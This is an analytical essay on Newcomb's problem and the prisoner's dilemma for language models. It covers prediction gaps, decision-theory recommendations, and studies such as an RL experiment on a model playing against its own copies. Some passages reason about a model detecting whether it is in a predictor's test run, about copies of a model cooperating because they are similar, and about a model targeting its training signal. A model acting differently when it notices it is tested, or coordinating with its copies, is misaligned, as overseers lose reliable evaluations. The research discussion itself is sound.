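Smolin and Wilder's formula shows why some choices are much easier to predict than others. When a model's belief is far from the threshold for acting, it almost always makes the same choice, so a rough estimate of the belief is enough to predict it. Near the threshold, the model acts about half the time, and nobody can predict a single run well. The most capable models nearly follow a fixed rule of acting whenever their belief exceeds a threshold, so their choices are unpredictable over a narrower range of beliefs. They also respond more consistently to equivalent instructions. Weaker models often need a higher probability to accept a bet than to take the same action described another way, so an observer has to study their choices under each form of instruction separately.

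Evidence is mixed on whether more capable models are more predictable. Smolin and Wilder found a clear trend in that direction across nine models, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, accuracy with explanations rose from 69.5% for Qwen3 0.6B to 82.1% for Qwen3 14B, but GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were no more predictable than Qwen3 14B. Each observer in that study had seen only one past answer and its explanation, so the results might have differed with a longer record. The two studies also measure somewhat different things: a model scores better in Smolin and Wilder's study when its decisions fit together across questions about one case, while the pairs of questions in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* test whether an observer can tell which details of a case affect the model's answers.

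A model can also be easy to predict because it is crude. Qwen3 0.6B nearly always gave the same answer, but language models predicted its choices less accurately than those of far more capable targets. How predictable a target is therefore depends on the observer's method. Counting past choices works best for a target that ignores the details of a case, and reading explanations works better for one that responds to them.

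### From published scores to a prediction gap

Calculating a prediction gap requires the observer's error rate for each choice separately, which the main scores in these studies do not provide. The false-change rates come closest, but they separate errors by whether the target's answer changed, not by which answer it gave. If a target gave both answers equally often, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy of 84.2% would mean a gap of 68 points. For a target like Qwen3 0.6B, which nearly always gives the same answer, an observer could reach near-perfect accuracy with no gap by always predicting that answer.

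Smolin and Wilder's scores are more informative because concordance does not depend on how common each choice is. For a decision between two options, it also sets a minimum for the gap. The observer predicts that the model will act whenever its forecast exceeds some cutoff. If A is the concordance, the best cutoff gives a gap of at least:

gap ≥ 1 − √(2 × (1 − A))

A concordance of 0.8 guarantees a gap of at least 37 points, 0.9 at least 55, and 0.95 at least 68. The gap could be somewhat smaller in practice because the observer has to find a good cutoff from past cases. The gap also comes from differences between cases, such as sicker and healthier patients.

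Abels and colleagues report accuracies for eleven possible actions, so an observer would first have to group the actions into two choices and count the errors for each. Levy and colleagues' correlations do not determine a gap either, because they measure only the order of the forecasts. But their forecaster could serve as a predictor in Newcomb's problem. After reading one transcript in which the target took one box, it would predict one box if it put the chance of a repeat above 50%, and both boxes otherwise. An experimenter could then run the target again on each prompt and count how often the forecaster had predicted one box when the target took one box and when it took both.

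## Is the accuracy reached enough for Newcomb-style reasoning to matter for language models?

With the standard payoffs, EDT recommends taking one box when the prediction gap exceeds 0.1 percentage points. The threshold rises to 10 points if the large prize is only ten times the small one. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, EDT recommends cooperating when two agents match more than 71% of the time, a gap of about 43 points. The table compares the main results so far with these thresholds.

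| Study and task | Score | Prediction gap | Comparison with the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smolin and Wilder, decisions of the most capable models | Concordance of 0.8 to 0.95 | At least 37 to 68 points | Above 0.1 and 10; above 43 if concordance exceeds about 0.84 |
| *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, best observer with explanations | 84.2% accuracy | 68 points if both answers are equally common | Above all three on that assumption |
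| Suzuki, copying one run of the same prompt | 86% to 100% accuracy | Requires counts of each answer | Unknown |
| Binder and colleagues, GPT-4o predicting itself | 49.4% accuracy, often with many possible answers | Not available from this score | Unknown |
| Blandfort and Pawar, average of other models' behavior | Correlation of 0.53 | Not available from a correlation | Unknown |
| Levy and colleagues, whether Qwen3.5-2B repeats its answer | Rank correlation of 0.74 | Not available from a correlation | Unknown |
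| Williams and colleagues, rates of misbehavior | Forecast and actual rates | Not available from rates | Unknown |

The gap may still be large where it is unknown, and the standard threshold is so low that almost any predictor with real skill would exceed it. However, none of these studies made a model's payoff depend on the prediction. Their gaps also describe what an outside observer would find by comparing many cases, such as sicker and healthier patients. A model making a choice has read its own case, so the gap it faces can be much smaller.

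### What models answer when asked

The blogger jacktlab put Newcomb's problem to several leading models and reported in a post, *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, that they all endorsed one-boxing. The test was informal, and because the puzzle is famous, the models' answers may repeat discussions of it in their training data.

DTBench, a benchmark by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, has more systematic questions. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that publishes the results, it contains 537 multiple-choice questions about situations in which an agent's decision is informative about similar agents, such as copies of itself. Of these, 407 have a correct answer, and random guessing scores 40%. The other 130 are about attitudes, such as whether the model recommends taking one box.

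*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gets 98% of the capability questions right. The best models therefore understand these problems well, but the score doesn't show which choice they would make, because a model can work out what both CDT and EDT recommend and still follow either one.

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory (FDT) in all 100 runs when asked which decision theory is correct. FDT recommends taking one box when the predictor runs or models the player's decision procedure.

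Such agreement makes a model easy to predict, but it also makes the prediction almost useless as evidence. If a model takes one box in 99% of runs, a predictor that always expects one box is 99% accurate but has a gap of zero, like the constant forecaster in the earlier example. To have a gap, the predictor would need to identify the situations in which the model takes both boxes. If the model never takes both boxes, the gap is undefined.

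Agreement between two models raises a similar difficulty. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) measures two models' similarity by the share of Newcomb-like questions they answer the same way, and reports that similarity signals can make models cooperate. Two models answering at random would agree on about 34% of the questions. Some questions test attitudes, such as whether to cooperate with an exact copy, but others test reasoning. One asks whether a player should wear a sleep mask before a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. Two models that each answer 98% of the reasoning questions correctly must agree on at least 96% of them, even if they would always make opposite choices in a prisoner's dilemma.

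### What models do when the choice has consequences

A model's answer to a hypothetical question may not match its choice when something is at stake. The blogger jacktlab points out that a player facing an unreliable predictor has a reason to praise one-boxing and then take both boxes. In jacktlab's pilot tests, models also chose to cooperate with a copy in a prisoner's dilemma less often than they chose to take one box, although the two problems have a similar structure.

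Trials with a real predictor are rare. According to Summify's automatic summary, a Computerphile video on YouTube shows one model forecasting Claude 3.5 Haiku's choice in Newcomb's problem. Establishing a gap requires many runs of each choice, so a single demonstration is not enough.

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* is closer to a real test, with copies of the model in place of the predictor. The researchers had Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, play a prisoner's dilemma against other runs of itself. If both players cooperate, each earns one point, and if both defect, neither earns anything. If only one cooperates, it loses a point and the defector gains two.

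A cooperator gives up one point to give its partner two. Defecting earns one point more whatever the partner does. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends cooperating only if the partner is more than 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate when the player cooperates than when it defects, since each percentage point adds 0.02 points to the player's expected score.

The researchers then trained the model by reinforcement learning. They sampled 16 runs for each of 32 prompts and scored each run by its average earnings against the others in its group. Training made responses more common if they scored above the group average. Defecting runs can never score below that average and cooperating runs can never score above it, so training favored defecting even though a group of cooperators earns more than a group of defectors.

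The training also changed the model's stated views on decision theory. When asked directly which decision theory is correct, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT after training as before. The number of runs in which it agreed that cooperating with a copy in this game is irrational rose from 0 of 20 to 18 of 20. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way.

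The environment was deliberately simple, and the researchers think companies are very unlikely to train production models in one like it. But the experiment shows that a record of a model's answers about Newcomb's problem can become outdated after a small amount of training, just as records of its other choices can.

Experiments with people show why real stakes and stated beliefs should be measured separately. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, offered participants a guaranteed $1 and a second box containing either $3 or nothing. Some participants were told, falsely, that an AI system had predicted their choice, and between 41% and 45% of them took only the second box. Among those told that a random device filled the box, between 15% and 26% did so.

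With these payoffs, EDT recommends taking one box only if the AI's accuracy is above 66.7%, but participants in the second study estimated it at about 62% on average. At that accuracy, one box is worth $1.86 and both boxes are worth $2.14. Participants who took one box also had similar beliefs about the accuracy to those who took both. Many participants therefore didn't choose by comparing expected values as EDT prescribes, and a model that recommends one box may not be doing so either.

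### What the chooser already knows

Neal argues that people could create a real Newcomb problem today, using a predictor that sorts players into categories by ordinary facts such as education or place of birth. Since nearly every human trait differs between groups, he considers it practically certain that such a predictor would be more than 50.05% accurate.

He also requires the predictor to be accurate from the player's point of view, given everything the player knows when choosing, which is a harder condition to meet. If players can work out the prediction in advance, they learn nothing new about the box from their choice, so EDT recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does.

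He illustrates this with a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger in which an oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. The contestant knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, so she can infer that the opaque box is empty. Although the oracle is right 99% of the time, this contestant does not face a Newcomb problem.

A language model could be in the same position. If it has read that every major model takes one box, and knows that the predictor checks only whether the player is a major model, it can infer that the box is full whatever it does next. EDT would then recommend taking both boxes, because the correlation in the record would no longer apply to the model's own choice.

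Partial knowledge usually reduces the gap without removing it. Neal considers a predictor that is 70% accurate overall, which gives a gap of 40 points. If players don't know their own category, the full gap remains. If they know they belong to the smaller of two categories, which contains 40% of the population, but know nothing about how either category behaves, they should expect an accuracy of 66%, or a gap of 32 points.

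Private information can weaken the evidence further. In one of Neal's examples, a player with an unusual trait that the predictor ignores and only 20% of players share should expect an accuracy of about 56%, or a gap of 12 points. In another, a player who already strongly suspects what the prediction is should put the chance of a one-box prediction at 77% after taking one box and 71% after taking both. That gap of about six points is still large enough for EDT to recommend taking one box with the standard payoffs.

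A player's knowledge of how it randomizes can remove the gap. In Neal's example, half of the players take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. The predictor can perfectly tell the two groups apart but cannot foresee any individual random draw, so it predicts one box for everyone in the first group and both boxes for everyone in the second. It is right about 80% of the players who take one box and 80% of those who take both. It therefore predicts one box for 80% of the first set of players and 20% of the second, a gap of 60 points. But a player who knows its own probability also knows that the prediction is the same whichever choice it makes, so for that player the gap is zero.

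A player that knows its own probability of taking one box is 0.8 also knows that the predictor predicted one box, so the opaque box is full. It gets $1,000,000 if the draw leads it to take one box and $1,001,000 if the draw leads it to take both. A player that knows its probability is 0.2 gets nothing or $1,000. In each case the prediction is the same for both choices, so the gap is zero and EDT recommends taking both boxes, even though the predictor is 80% accurate about each player.

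Neal treats randomizing as rare among human players, but language models normally do it at any temperature above zero, and the predictor makes its forecast without knowing the random draws. If the model knew its choice rate exactly, its choice would give it no evidence about the prediction.

### How well a model would have to know itself

Models may not know their own choice rates. Blandfort and Pawar found that models' self-reports understated these rates by 19 points on average. If a model is unsure whether it usually takes one box, its choice gives it evidence about its rate, and therefore about the prediction.

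A short calculation shows how much it learns. Suppose the predictor runs the model once on the same prompt and predicts that it will make the same choice again. Let r be the model's true rate of taking one box, and suppose the model's uncertainty about r has mean μ and variance v. The probability that both runs take one box is the average of r², which equals μ² + v. Dividing this by μ, the probability that the current run takes one box, gives:

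p₁ = μ + v / μ

The same reasoning for a run that takes both boxes gives:

p₂ = μ − v / (1 − μ)

Subtracting the second from the first gives the gap as the model should estimate it:

gap = v / (μ × (1 − μ))

If the model knows its rate exactly, v and the gap are both zero. The table gives the gap for other levels of uncertainty, measured by the standard deviation (the square root of v).

| What the model believes about its rate | Gap | EDT, standard boxes | EDT, Kimi's game |
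|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 90% | 0 | Both boxes | Defect |
| 90%, uncertain by 5 points | 2.8 points | One box | Defect |
| 50%, uncertain by 19 points | 14 points | One box | Defect |
| Any rate equally likely | 33 points | One box | Defect |
| 0% or 100%, equally likely | 100 points | One box | Cooperate |

The reply therefore works for the standard Newcomb problem. A model that takes one box about half the time would have to know its rate to within about 1.6 points to bring the gap below 0.1 points. Even the version of Llama that Binder and colleagues trained to predict itself misjudged its probabilities by 8.7 points on average on one dataset. But in Kimi's game, the gap has to exceed 50 points for EDT to recommend cooperation, and ordinary uncertainty about a choice rate is not enough to produce that.

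Neal gets a similar result for a prisoner's dilemma with the amounts from Newcomb's problem. EDT recommends cooperating if a player's knowledge of people like itself amounts to having seen fewer than about 1,000 of them choose, half cooperating and half defecting. With more observations, the player's own choice changes its estimate of what the other player will do too little to justify cooperating.

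A language model can be confidently wrong about how often it makes a given choice. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer under pressure. A model that certain would treat a contrary choice as a fluke, so it would estimate the gap to be close to zero.

Second, giving a model a record of its choices changes the prompt, which may change how often it makes each choice. Blandfort and Pawar described this fixed-point problem for fine-tuning, but here it arises without any training.

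The reply also has the odd consequence that a model strictly following EDT would sometimes refuse free information. Suppose a model in Neal's example doesn't know whether its probability is 0.8 or 0.2, and considers them equally likely. By EDT's calculation, taking one box is worth $800,000 and taking both is worth $201,000. If the model looked up its probability first, it would take both boxes whatever it found, which is worth $501,000 on average, so it would refuse to look. This assumes that such offers are too rare to affect the predictor's data.

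Neal considers this kind of reasoning irrational. He argues that if a player would take both boxes whatever they discovered, they should take both without making the discovery. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, replies that the player faces a different problem after learning the fact, because their choice is no longer a symptom of what is in the box. He thinks anyone who insists on the same answer in both situations is assuming that EDT is wrong.

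A model that reasons before answering may learn about its own tendencies from that reasoning. Defenders of evidential decision theory (EDT) have long used a similar point, known as the tickle defense. In their standard example, a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Once smokers notice the desire, smoking gives them no further evidence about the lesion, so EDT doesn't advise against it. Similarly, a model that has written a long argument for one box already has evidence, before it answers, of how it tends to reason.

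According to Neal, Ahmed answers that the common cause may affect how an agent deliberates, and that an agent can't know where its deliberation will lead until it decides. If so, a model's final answer would remain evidence until its reasoning settled that answer. This fits Smolin and Wilder's finding that about half of the variation in a model's probability estimates depended on which reasoning it had written.

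### Deterministic models and predictors that run them

If a model always makes the same choice on a given prompt, one earlier run is enough to predict it. The model may not know which choice that is, but it knows that its rate is either 0% or 100%. Its choice therefore fully reveals the prediction, and the gap is 100 points. The choice would provide no evidence only if the model already knew what it would choose.

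Some of Kimi's responses blurred the distinction between having the same probability of cooperating and making the same choice. In a response from the first step of training, the model noted that its opponent had the same weights and instructions, then concluded that their choices would match because the model is deterministic "or nearly so". But the copies were sampled separately. If a model cooperates in 60% of runs, two copies make the same choice only 52% of the time, and once this rate is known, one copy's choice is no evidence about the other's. Identical weights, prompts and settings guarantee the same rate, but they guarantee the same choice only if that rate is 0% or 100%.

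Neal notes that a predictor could perfectly predict an artificial intelligence running on an ordinary digital computer by running a faster copy of it in the same artificial environment. In practice, the rounding differences described earlier would occasionally make the copy's answer differ from the original's on a hosted model.

A predictor that runs the model also creates a new possibility. The run now making the choice could be the predictor's own test run. Neal analyzes this for a predictor that simulates a human player's thoughts in such detail that the simulation is conscious and can't tell that it is a simulation. If this run is the simulation, choosing one box causes the predictor to put the million in the box. If it is the real player, choosing one box only forfeits $1,000. With equal chances of being either, and equal concern for the real player's winnings, the expected causal benefit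 of taking one box is:

½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

CDT then also recommends taking one box, so the two theories agree. Neal says the correct decision for artificial agents may differ from the human one and may depend on questions such as whether two identical runs are two conscious beings or one. However, the causal calculation requires only that the run can't rule out being the test and cares about the final payoff.

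If the predictor takes a majority of three runs, a single test run matters only when the other two disagree. With p as the probability of taking one box, and one chance in four of being the real run, the benefit becomes:

¾ × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − ¼ × $1,000

Taking one box is better until p, the probability of doing so, reaches about 99.98%. Above that, the other test runs almost never disagree, and taking both boxes becomes slightly better. The best policy is therefore to take one box about 99.98% of the time, which earns eight cents more on average than always taking one box. The gain is trivial, but it shows that the test runs and the real run need not be treated as a single player making a single choice.

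Observers who sample a model in this way need to use the exact prompt the model will face. If the test prompt is visibly different, for example because it calls the problem hypothetical, a model facing the real problem that notices the difference knows it is not in the test, and the causal argument for taking one box no longer applies.

### What each decision theory recommends

The theories differ on what kind of connection between choice and prediction should matter. The table shows what each one recommends for three kinds of predictor, with the standard payoffs.

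| How the predictor works | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages other models' behavior | One box if the model's estimated gap exceeds 0.1 points | Both boxes | Probably both boxes |
| Studies the model's own past choices | One box on the same condition | Both boxes | Probably one box if the record reflects the same decision procedure |
| Runs the model on the same prompt | One box on the same condition | One box if this run could be the test, otherwise both | One box |

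Under evidential decision theory (EDT), it doesn't matter why a model's choice correlates with the prediction. The correlation can be relevant even if the prediction uses only the average behavior of other models. If the model considers itself typical and is unsure how most models behave, its own choice is evidence about theirs, and so about the prediction.

Neal's impersonal Newcomb problem is a similar case. The predictor makes the same prediction for everybody, based on what most people do. Players know that either 80% or 20% of people take one box, but not which. A player who starts out thinking both equally likely, and who sees itself as typical, should raise its probability for the 80% figure to 0.8 after choosing one box. EDT recommends taking one box because the opaque box is then probably full.

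But all the players find the same amount in the opaque box, so whatever that amount is, those who take both boxes earn $1,000 more than those who take one. The usual objection to two-boxing, that one-boxers end up richer, therefore fails here. Neal thinks the prisoner's dilemma is closer to this case than to the standard problem, because the other player's choice is not a prediction made for one particular person.

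Under CDT, even a gap of 100 points is irrelevant if the model's choice cannot affect the prediction. Neal attributes the correlation to common causes, such as shared background, and holds that taking both boxes is better whatever those causes are. For language models, these causes could include similar training text and fine-tuning.

Under FDT, the right choice depends on whether the prediction depends on the output of the model's decision procedure. A prediction made by running the model does. A prediction from a record of past choices does if the same procedure produced them, though a record from an earlier version or from very different prompts might not count. A prediction made by averaging other models' choices would stay the same if the target's procedure gave a different answer, so on a strict reading FDT recommends taking both boxes. A defender of FDT could object that models trained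 on the same text share part of their decision procedure, but it is unclear how much they must share for the prediction to count as modeling the procedure.

Sjölander's causal model compares what players would earn under different theories. At one extreme, the theory completely determines the prediction, and followers of EDT receive $1,000,000 while followers of CDT receive $1,000. At the other, the theory has no effect on the prediction, and followers of CDT receive $1,000 more on average than followers of EDT. Under his assumptions, any two theories that always recommend the same act earn the same, so FDT does as well as EDT if both recommend one box. A theory that randomizes could do better than either, as one does against Neal's predictor with three simulations.

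The Kimi experiment shows that even people who favor FDT can disagree with its usual recommendation to cooperate. One reader commented that FDT and similar theories would probably recommend defecting in that setting. A possible reason is that the training rewarded each run for scoring above its group's average. If all the copies cooperate, or all defect, each scores exactly the average. Switching together from defecting to cooperating would earn every copy an extra point in the game but would not change the training signal. Whether FDT recommends cooperation therefore depends on whether the model's goal is the points in the game or the training signal.
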